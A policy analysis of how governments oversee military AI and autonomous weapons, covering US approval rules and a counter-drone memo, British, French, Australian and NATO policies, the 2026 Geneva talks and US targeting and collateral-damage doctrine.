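According to CSIS, the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Yearly reviews of the directive suit software better than large weapons, which develop more slowly. If a weapon takes four years to get from its first review to its second, officials could judge it under rules that have changed four times since engineers settled the design. A revision should therefore state which changes apply to weapons already in development.

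### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

The counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 is a well-documented example of how the department now shortens approvals. It does not change senior review, but many of the weapons it covers probably never go through that review, because the 2023 directive exempts supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden attacks and weapons that only jam drones. The ordinary checks that the memo speeds up are almost the only checks these exempt weapons get.

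Whether the 10-day target for legal reviews makes them less careful depends on why they used to take longer. Under Little's law, the average number of open cases equals the number of new cases a month multiplied by the months each one takes. An office that receives six requests a month and takes two months over each therefore has twelve open at a time. To finish each in ten days, a third of a month, it can have only two open. If most of the files were waiting in a queue, the office can clear the backlog once and then keep up without any loss of care. If the lawyers were working on each file for the whole two months, the office needs more lawyers or they have to ask fewer questions.

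The deadline runs from when the information is judged complete, so that judgment also matters. A short file may be enough for a net that tangles a drone, but reviewers of a gun used near an airport need test data on what else its software might shoot at. A lawyer under pressure may accept the file as complete without that data.

The ban on repeating safety reviews of an unchanged weapon avoids duplicate work, but a repeated review sometimes catches what an earlier one missed. If each review independently has a 70% chance of finding a fault, one review misses it 30% of the time, while three reviews all miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Real reviewers use similar methods and read each other's reports, so the actual gain is smaller. The department could use some of the effort saved to make the one remaining review more thorough.

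Early approvals for weapons that test well may be "interim, conditional, or time-bound", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Troops can then use a weapon while officials complete the long-term paperwork. An approval limited to one base and ninety days, for example, would let the department learn from real use while putting few people at risk. But the "or" means a conditional approval need not have an end date, and removing a weapon from a base that has come to rely on it is hard.

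Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the department's counter-drone work. Written reasons discourage lazy refusals and could warn other bases about a real fault. The published accounts don't mention a similar requirement for approvals, so an official with a doubtful test report has more to write and defend if she refuses than if she agrees. A fairer rule would also make her sign a statement of any known problem when she approves.

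Silence does not count as approval, but if an approver does not act within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's office. This should draw attention to requests that nobody has read. But a tester who is waiting for a second trial will also miss the deadline, and may approve the weapon rather than explain the wait to the secretary's staff.

The memo does not, however, authorise breaking the law or compromising public safety. ExecutiveGov reports that the department will count a delivery as a success only if operators can use the system lawfully and safely, which includes having the training to do so.

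Under the corrected copy, dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", Vincent reports. The correction changed the lawyers' role. The September text assigned a deputy general counsel to help coordinate a fielding review. The new copy drops that line and sends completed legal reviews to the general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The change may be only administrative, since other parts of the department still write the reviews. But the adviser works for the body responsible for getting these weapons into use, and the Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

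A revised directive could adopt some of these rules for senior review. A 30-day deadline for escalation would stop a request from stalling among three offices. But requiring written reasons only for refusals would be a mistake, because the review is worth little unless each official is willing to refuse.

### What Congress may write into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would put the existing review into law and add requirements for the weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and give operators adequate monitoring data. The 2023 directive permits munitions that keep searching for targets after they lose their communications link. Read literally, the draft would forbid them unless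 an automatic time limit counts as a way to stop them.

In the same draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so it is not hostile to them. Its rules largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. The House committee's version is much looser. It requires the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but lets the department decide how to resolve most of them. The difference matters because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive and notify Congress afterwards, but cannot repeal a statute.

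On 4 December it was still unclear which provisions would survive. The day before, Senate majority leader John Thune had taken the first procedural step towards a vote on a large package that might include the defence bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Thune said the text might come out that weekend. The main unresolved dispute was over money for the war with Iran, not autonomous weapons. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, so legislators would have only a few days to examine whatever negotiators had agreed on AI.

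If the negotiators drop the Senate's rules, the rules could return next year. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The rules would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build autonomous and robotic capabilities and provide them to all the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A planning team called Project Agincourt wants the command to reach a basic working level by 1 October 2027. According to Vincent, its memo of 30 November sets deadlines of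 31 December for discussing the command's proposed purchasing and "service-like" powers with Congress and 7 January for sending the president a nominee for commander.

The same three officials would still conduct senior reviews unless the department changes the directive. But if the command had service-like powers, it would presumably propose its own drones for review and decide which ones are exempt, as the services do now. It might apply the definitions more consistently than several services do, and it would gain experience with this kind of weapon. The drawback is that one general could want a weapon, buy it, declare it exempt and train the troops who use it. The Senate's draft bill proposes a similar command, which would also write doctrine and employ its forces through other commands.

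A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for it in the defence bill as doubtful. The planners' fallback, set out in their memo, is that without legislation the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

Delegation could give the commander power to buy drones, but the directive assigns the power to approve autonomous weapons to particular offices. The department would presumably have to amend the directive to give the commander a vote. No published plan proposes this, though the department could do so in the overdue revision. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned weapons, so its commander would have a strong reason to approve them. He could usefully give the three officials evidence, but he should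 not replace any of them.

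## What do other governments require, and what have states agreed?

The United States decides whether a weapon needs senior approval by what the weapon can do, while Britain decides by how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually cited as JSP 936, contains the British rules, which cover much more than weapons. They also apply to image recognition in surveillance, software that proposes courses of action, and language models in personnel departments. A headquarters program that ranks targets therefore falls under the British policy but not under the American directive.

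### Who approves military AI in Britain

Every project has to assess its ethical risks at the outset, and again if a material change alters them. Staff weigh impact and likelihood together and give the project one of five ratings, which determines who must approve it:

- minor or moderate: the command or agency that runs the project, which may delegate the decision further down;
- major: a department-wide body, such as the committees that approve military requirements and investments;
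- severe or critical: the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers "by exception".

The policy gives special attention to AI in weapons that strike targets and to "novel and contentious" uses. Staff must refer such projects to the ministry's AI policy unit, but apparently only "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". So a weapon's ability to pick its own targets does not by itself trigger review at the top of the ministry. In theory, the army could rate a tank-hunting drone as a moderate risk and approve it alone, while a target-ranking program rated critical went to ministers. The American directive would instead require senior review of the drone, not the program.

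The British approach fits the danger better, since a program that serves many units can do more harm than one drone. But it depends on an accurate risk rating. The policy uses "residual" risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a drone chooses a wrong target on 4% of flights, and its designers expect the operator to stop nine out of ten of those attacks. The residual rate is 0.4%. If tired operators stop only half of them, the rate is 2%, five times as high, but the project may already have avoided senior review because of the lower estimate. At least for weapons, it would be safer to use the risk without safeguards to decide who must review the project, and the risk with safeguards to decide whether to approve it.

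Staff must analyse a system's impact on people in every mode and at every level of autonomy. For each agreed context of use, they must set out where people are involved and who is accountable, and reassess this if the context changes. For example, an army that had planned to use a drone in open desert would have to reassess before using it on a busy supply road. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable limits, the ministry must take it out of use until somebody at the right level has reviewed it.

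In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice that staff ought to follow as far as they can. For example, when a program such as targeting software advises an operator, staff "should" identify other sources of information, to show how much the operator relies on the program, but they don't have to. Even the compulsory requirements are flexible. A covering note describes much of the policy as "the aiming point or ideal end state", and a team that cannot comply may tailor the requirements after assessing the extra risk. The policy binds the ministry's own staff, but it is not a statute, and the ministry can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament. The ministry has promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

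Britain's JSP 936 does not list acceptable weapons, because the ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The standard is "meaningful human control", which is the campaigners' phrase, exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". The second phrase is close to the American one and, like it, sets no minimum level of involvement.

### The responsible senior officers

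Each large command or agency must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 bodies that had done so by October 2025, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the agency that makes nautical charts. Each body's executive board must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement on the body's ethical use of AI, with auditable evidence.

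The British officers' role is "strategic and facilitative", according to the ministry's report. They make sure that their organisation has training, a way to report serious risks to more senior people, and people responsible for each part of the work. Unlike the three American officials, they do not approve weapons, and the report says they do not test, certify or deploy systems either. If a drone confuses a bus with a troop carrier, the project's managers should have dealt with that risk, and the senior officer should have made sure that those managers had someone to report it to.

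The handover rule is the most promising part of the arrangement. When a system moves from developers to an operational command, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. This comes close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, and it could have closed the gap in the school bus case if the officer had passed the warning on to the people who launched the weapon.

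In 2025 the ministry described all this as at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a few reported that they were not yet using AI. The report concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. However, it relied on the organisations' own statements, and an organisation that has overlooked a risk is unlikely to report it.

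Before Britain uses AI or data from another country, the senior officers or their delegates must satisfy themselves that it meets British policy, which will be difficult. *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes an agreement of 24 August 2026 that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. In September, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a further partnership on AI and autonomy with the United States. Combat footage should help recognition software find Russian tanks under netting. It may teach the software much less about civilian traffic in another country, and a British officer would have to notice that gap in data collected by somebody else. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the ministry puts its rules into practice.

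### Did Britain decide to let machines choose targets?

The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported at the end of May 2026 that British defence ministers were re-examining the rule that people should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. It said some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) repeated the story on 1 June, describing the plan as one that officials were "considering".

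The armed forces minister, Al Carns, gave the official answer in the article. He said there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to take the human out "when required", because its enemies would not care about having one. He also insisted that this was consistent with existing policy: "We have strict rules and regulations, we'll stick to them." The article is evidence of a debate and of one minister's opinion, but it does not show that Britain has changed its rules.

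Carns has a reasonable argument about the wording. The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", but it does not require a person to choose each target. He pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, though doing so could put significant pressure on the legal rules about responsibility and civilian protection. The constraint that ministers were supposedly re-examining was therefore looser than the report suggested. The officials who want human involvement to be optional would still have to change the policy, because it requires some.

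Britain's other promise, about fully autonomous weapons, is weaker than it looks because the government defines them narrowly. In 2024 the government told the UN that it had no such weapons and no intention of developing them, and Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reported that the ministry was still saying this in 2026. The government defined them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A weapon that selects many targets by itself is therefore not fully autonomous if the ministry considers the human involvement appropriate. An outsider could show that the ministry had broken the promise only by disputing that judgment.

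The ministry is now committing money and staff to military AI faster than it is updating its rules. In January 2026 it gave 26 companies four-year contracts for decision-support software under the Asgard programme, which is meant to help the army find and strike targets sooner and further away. In February it began a review of the regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, an article by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, reports that ministers have also exempted a £100 million AI taskforce from "standard financial and procedural controls" and that the ministry has replaced its AI ethics panel with a new expert group. The ethics panel helped write the principles behind JSP 936. If the taskforce's exemptions also cover JSP 936, the most urgent projects would face the fewest checks, but it is unclear whether they do.

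### France, Australia and NATO

France's main distinction is between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons. In an April 2021 opinion, its defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, said France should renounce fully autonomous weapons, partly because they would break the chain of command. It defined these as weapons that can change their own rules of operation, including those on attacking targets, beyond any framework set for them, and act without the military command's assessment of the situation. The committee accepted partially autonomous weapons, which a commander may assign tasks such as identifying, classifying and attacking targets, within limits of time and space and under conditions that the commander sets.

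France draws this line in a very different place from the United States. A drone that hunts one model of tank inside a boundary needs senior review under American policy, but in French terms it is only partially autonomous, because the commander assessed the situation and set the limits. Even the nine-hour radar hunt described earlier might count as partially autonomous. So a French minister who rejects "fully autonomous" weapons is not rejecting everything an American official would call autonomous. The committee's opinion is advisory and has force only to the extent that the minister adopts it and turns it into orders.

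Australia spreads control across several stages rather than relying on one decisive approval. Its 2019 paper for the UN talks describes a system that begins with the legal framework and the weapon's design, continues through testing, training, the choice of a weapon for a particular mission and the orders for its use, and ends with a review after the attack. Engineers, lawyers, trainers and commanders each make some of the decisions. This means a commander does not have to correct a designer's mistakes in seconds, but everyone may assume that the judgement was made at another stage.

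The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) apply to AI across the department, the armed forces and the submarine agency. The Australian Signals Directorate, which collects electronic intelligence, follows its own ethical framework. A target list that draws on AI from both Defence and the Directorate would therefore be subject to two sets of rules before it reached a commander.

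NATO adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. They are a political commitment, and NATO does not approve its members' weapons. When Britain published JSP 936, a NATO board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. That standard could eventually give the principles some practical force, because a ministry might refuse to buy a system that failed it.

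| | Who decides | When | Does the rule bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Three senior officials | Before formal development and before fielding | On the department, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver |
| Britain | A command, a department-wide body, the second permanent secretary or ministers, depending on risk | At the start of a project and after material changes | On ministry staff, who may tailor it |
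| France | The minister and the command, with the ethics committee's advice | Before a weapon enters service, and again when a commander sets its limits | The committee's opinion does not |
| Australia | Engineers, lawyers, trainers and commanders in turn | Throughout the weapon's life | As internal policy |
| NATO | Each member state | Throughout the system's life | Politically, not legally |

Britain, France and Australia have also joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires them to review the legality of new weapons. This treaty duty is the firmest obligation any of the three has in this area.

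The allies may not hold these positions for long. The Financial Times describes a growing debate within NATO about whether to relax ethical limits to compete with Russia. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference, while one theory in the Latvian military was that the drones had locked on to the wrong site by themselves, possibly after jamming confused them. Both sides of the NATO debate can cite the accident, because armies want autonomy to cope with jamming, but if the Latvian theory is right, jamming can also make autonomous weapons less reliable.

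### What China, Russia, India and Israel accept

China supports a ban on a kind of weapon that hardly any general would want. In 2018 it told the UN talks that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. Its position paper that year gave such weapons five features, and a 2022 paper used the same features to define an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

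- it is lethal;
- no person intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China appears to want a ban only on weapons that have all five features. The ban would therefore not cover a drone with a working off switch, or one that cannot be recalled but has a fixed library of targets. The fourth feature adds almost nothing to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons. China calls the remaining weapons "acceptable", even highly autonomous ones, if they stay under human control. It can thus favour a ban in Geneva without giving up any weapon it is known to be building.

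Russia considers the existing law of war sufficient and opposes a new treaty. It agrees that people must control weapons but wants each state to choose what form that control takes, and it has objected that "meaningful human control" is a political notion with no legal basis. Cole and Wilkinson cite a report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. If each state defines control for itself, Russia can reply that whoever launched the drone controlled it, even though such an attack would seem to contradict Russia's acceptance of human control.

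India has argued that a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would be premature and that states should discuss these weapons only in the Geneva talks, where the main military powers take part. In December 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, partly because it feared a process that would rival those talks. Israel, like the United States, prefers the word "judgement" to "control", and has said at the talks that human judgement will always be part of using these weapons. It too considers existing law sufficient. Neither India nor Israel has joined the 1977 protocol, so neither has a treaty duty to review new weapons.

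These four governments can all endorse the sentence "humans must remain responsible for the use of force", but they have kept the right to decide what it means. This is why agreement on principles in Geneva has been much easier than agreement on rules.

### A ban for some weapons and rules for the rest

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so one member can block a proposal. A group of government experts has done most of the work on autonomous weapons.

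By 2023 the experts had agreed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that is incapable of complying with the law of war. They also agreed that states must, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and train the people who use it. These are largely the same factors as in the definitions of human control, but without any numbers. The chair's draft in 2025 went further and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American term "judgement", the campaigners' term "control" and the British term "context-appropriate". It gives each of them something to support, but a government could satisfy it either with a careful decision at launch or with a person watching each attack.

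Most proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the others, but they differ on which to ban. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. The international campaign Stop Killer Robots would ban those that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A group of European states including France and Germany proposed in 2022 to ban only weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

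The Red Cross, European and Chinese approaches would treat Ukraine's Saker Scout, a drone already in use, differently. The drone searches for 47 preset categories of military equipment and also for infantry, according to the Financial Times. The Red Cross would ban it from targeting infantry and restrict how it targets equipment. The European proposal would probably allow both uses as long as a commander had set the drone's limits. China's test would also allow it unless it had all five features at once.

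Banning weapons that target people has a practical advantage over the alternatives, because an inspector who can examine the software can check whether "person" is a target category but can't tell from it whether humans have "meaningful control". The ban would not protect people inside vehicles, since a drone that targets trucks or tanks will kill their crews. It would still prevent a machine from classifying a soldier trying to surrender on foot or a farmer carrying a spade, which are the cases where recognition is hardest.

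### The Review Conference of November 2026

Shortly before the conference, the experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

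The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and that on the last night delegates argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian account that draws on the Guardian and the Associated Press, puts most of the blame on Russia but notes that the United States did not support binding rules either. Ukraine, which depends on these drones more than almost any other country, was among the states that backed or could accept a protocol.

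The members agreed to give the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted such an instrument finished by the end of 2026. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told reporters the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

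Nakamitsu's description is fair but incomplete. The new mandate is to produce an instrument, whereas the old one produced elements of one. But none of the states that opposed a binding text in November has promised to accept one in 2028, and the consensus rule will still apply. Even a finished protocol would bind only the states that consented to it. Supporters mainly gained a complete text, which they could take elsewhere if the talks fail again.

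Some observers and former military officials already want states to prepare for a process outside the convention, according to InfoCom. When states failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines under the same convention in the 1990s, a group of governments negotiated their own treaty and opened it for signature in 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined, though the treaty probably made mines harder to sell and more embarrassing to use. Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban, because a mine is easy to recognise, whereas an update can turn an ordinary drone into an autonomous one overnight. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which suggests that such a ban is weakest in countries that expect to fight.

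Supporters of a treaty can keep negotiating in Geneva, where the major military powers can veto any rules, or negotiate a separate treaty that those powers can ignore. A separate treaty looks like the better option if the Geneva talks fail in 2028, mainly because it could set a clear minimum that allies, arms buyers and courts might refer to. But starting one now would give Russia and the United States an excuse to abandon the Geneva talks, where the new mandate has at least obliged them to discuss a text.

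### Votes and summits

Support is much wider in the General Assembly than in Geneva because no state has a veto in the Assembly and its resolutions are not binding. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, 3 voted against and 15 abstained. A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, joined Russia in opposing the new one. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, supported a call to negotiate an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement that Anews quotes. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December.

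The 163 governments supported a call for "an instrument", which could be a political declaration rather than a binding treaty. Only about 100 countries asked for binding rules in November. The other sixty or so include governments that will vote for a general aim in New York but have not decided what they would give up. Campaigners need to persuade these governments, since Russia and the United States are unlikely to change their minds first.

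Governments have also discussed military AI at a series of summits called REAIM, for "responsible AI in the military domain", which cover decision-support software as well as weapons. The first, in The Hague in 2023, ended with a call to action that the United States and China endorsed. About 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 countries signed, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign.

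The 20 principles they signed affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing, training and, where security allows, sharing information about national oversight. The signatories already accept most of this at home. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign. The clause on sharing information may be the most useful, because Britain could publish how many AI projects its ministry has rated severe or critical, and how many of those it has turned down, without a treaty.

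## Who approves a strike, and who answers for it?

Governments that disagree on most other questions about military AI accept that people must be responsible for an attack. In the American armed forces, a strike planned a week ahead passes through intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers and at least one commander before a pilot receives the order. Software can now do part of the work at most of these steps, which makes it harder to say who should answer for a strike on the wrong building.

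### From objective to assessment

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into six phases. This is the newest public edition, although the department revised the publication in September 2024 and April 2026.

Suppose an enemy is firing rockets at a port. In the first phase, the joint force commander, who leads all the services in the operation, sets the objective, the priorities and the criteria for identifying a target. In the second, analysts work out what the rocket force depends on, such as launchers, fuel and ammunition stores, and assemble an electronic folder on each possible target. Intelligence agencies such as the CIA then vet the folders. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, each folder should already contain basic information on likely collateral damage and on what intelligence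 a strike would gain or lose. Staff then rank the targets for the whole force.

In the third phase, staff match weapons to targets. In the fourth, the commander approves the list and staff assign each strike to a unit. In the fifth, the unit plans and carries out its mission, and somebody must confirm again that the target is what the folder describes. In the sixth, analysts assess the damage and whether it had the intended effect. If the rockets keep coming, the cycle starts again with better information. The phases overlap, and a staff may work on several at once.

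AI is probably used most in the second phase, to find, identify and rank possible targets. The main American platform for this, the Maven Smart System, takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises her reporting that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures are second-hand, and "process" could mean anything from noticing a vehicle to preparing a complete target folder. But if each of the 5,000 needed twenty minutes of human checking, checking them all would fill more than 200 eight-hour shifts every day.

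In the third phase, software can suggest which aircraft could reach a target with a suitable bomb, and other tools map the area where the explosion would endanger civilians. Image recognition can then compare pictures taken before and after the strike.

American commanders distinguish AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, from AI that controls it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That distinction is hard to apply to ranking. If software ranks 300 suspected ammunition stores and the staff can examine only 50, the ranking in practice determines which 250 nobody examines. Missing a real store is bad for the port, but the danger to civilians comes from ordinary warehouses that the software ranks near the top.

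### Planned strikes and sudden ones

In American doctrine, a strike is "deliberate" if staff knew of the target in time to put it in a plan. Some planned strikes have a fixed time, while others are on call, meaning staff have prepared the attack and are waiting for the target to appear. "Dynamic" targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours. These include known targets that were not included on the current list and targets that nobody expected.

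An earlier edition of the U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. A strike on a mobile rocket launcher can be planned in advance if the launcher returns to the same garage every night, while a bunker that a drone has just discovered may need a decision within the hour.

Dynamic targeting compresses the cycle into finding the target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing and approving an attack, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of care as in deliberate targeting, but accept that staff may know less about the target. They consider a target fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it, which leaves a lot to the judgement of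 whoever is on duty.

Even a hurried strike can rest on a senior officer's decision. Only the joint force commander may designate a target as "time-sensitive", such as a ship carrying chemical weapons towards the force, and by doing so the commander accepts a higher risk. The officer on duty then has to recognise that a particular ship fits the category. If software does this instead, the commander has also accepted the risk of its errors, perhaps without knowing how common they are.

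### How high a decision goes

Engagement authority starts at the top of the chain of command, and each commander delegates part of it to subordinates. The president and the defence secretary set the rules of engagement for an operation. These rules determine who may approve which strikes, and how much expected civilian harm requires a higher commander to decide. If the rules include no such threshold, the commander responsible for the region can set one.

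Requiring a senior officer's approval can slow strikes. David Deptula, a retired general who helped run the air campaign in Afghanistan in 2001, recalled that at first no one could drop a bomb in the country without the approval of one four-star general. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, that the rules once made the United States miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. The magazine suggests that AI could vet targets faster and more accurately. That might persuade a general to delegate more, but if he still reviews every file, faster vetting will only leave more files waiting for him.

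Commanders of any rank may not attack hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other places on the no-strike list unless the site's status changes. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a school loses its protection if the enemy stores weapons there, and the regional commander or a delegate may then approve an attack on it. A hospital is entitled to a warning first. When a protected site lies inside a military base, staff must assume that it still serves its civilian purpose unless they have confirmed otherwise. Because the list may be incomplete, analysts must also search pictures of the area for protected sites missing from it. The pictures should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander allows it and nothing suggests that the area has changed.

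The legal adviser, a military lawyer on the commander's staff, advises on the law of war, the rules of engagement and agreements with host countries. The lawyer does not decide whether to strike. A commander can reject the advice, but would have to justify doing so in any later investigation.

### Estimating who will be hurt

Staff use collateral damage estimation to predict harm to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 edition of the method is no longer current, because a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites an edition dated 31 July 2024. The newer edition does not seem to be public, so some details may have changed.

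The method consists of five questions. Has anyone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon or method of attack spare them? If not, how many casualties should be expected? Is that number excessive for the military advantage, or does it require a higher commander's decision?

Analysts draw a hazard area around the target. Its radius includes the reach of the explosion and the total error, which combines the error in delivering the weapon with the error in locating the target:

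total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

If the two errors are 6 and 8 metres, for example, they combine to 10 metres. Staff start at the first of five levels, using a radius large enough for nearly any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. If the area contains nothing protected, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise they move up through the levels, choosing a more precise weapon or a fuse that makes the bomb explode inside the building or underground. These restrictions protect civilians, but can make the attack more likely to fail or more dangerous for the aircrew. If a civilian building remains in the area at the fourth level, staff estimate casualties at the fifth.

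At the first three levels, "low" still means that the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept a risk of just under 10% that an unprotected person standing in the open will be seriously wounded. If ten people each faced an independent 9% risk, the chance that at least one would be seriously wounded would be about 61%.

The 2015 method also uses a casualty cut-off value. If the estimate exceeds it, the target becomes "sensitive" and must go through a separate review, which can reach the defence secretary or the president.

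### The same building, a different commander

All the numbers in this example are invented, including the threshold. An enemy ammunition store stands beside a row of workshops. The hazard area covers 600 square metres of workshop floor. Population tables suggest one person for every 100 square metres at night, and the staff expect the planned bomb to kill or injure half the people in that space. In simplified form:

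600 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 3 casualties

The rules of engagement let a one-star general approve strikes with an estimate of up to five, so he can decide.

An hour before the attack, a drone films washing lines and cooking fires at the workshops. Displaced families have moved in, so the staff now assume four people for every 100 square metres. The estimate of civilian casualties rises to 12, and the decision moves up to the four-star regional commander, perhaps with a further review in Washington.

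The staff first look for a way to reduce the harm. A smaller bomb with a delayed fuse would affect only 200 square metres of the workshops. That would lower the estimate to four, and the decision would return to the one-star general, but the bomb might not destroy the store. The staff could also wait until the families go out, though they may never all be out at once.

The threshold determines who decides, but it does not make a strike lawful. Four casualties would be excessive if the store is nearly empty, and twelve might not be if it holds the rockets that will hit the port tomorrow. The one-star general still has to judge whether the expected casualties are excessive when the estimate is below five.

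If software had analysed the drone's video and missed the families, the estimate would have stayed at three and the four-star commander would never have seen the file. An underestimate misleads the first commander and also keeps the file from the second, who might have caught the mistake. A partial remedy would be to estimate a range and use its upper end to determine who decides, so that an estimate of "between two and fourteen" would send the file to the higher commander.

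Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected that without such a number nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process is rigorous and regularly updated. Without a number, the general in the example would have to decide for himself whether twelve casualties were too many for him to approve alone. A threshold for referring decisions to a higher commander seems worth keeping, even under a different name, although staff may come to treat five casualties as an allowance.

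### What the estimate leaves out

The target in the example is full of explosives, but the 2015 method does not account for secondary explosions, because no one can predict them consistently. It includes only a reminder for commanders to keep them in mind. If the rockets in the store go off, the estimated hazard area could be far too small. The method also assumes that the weapon works, and does not count people passing in the street.

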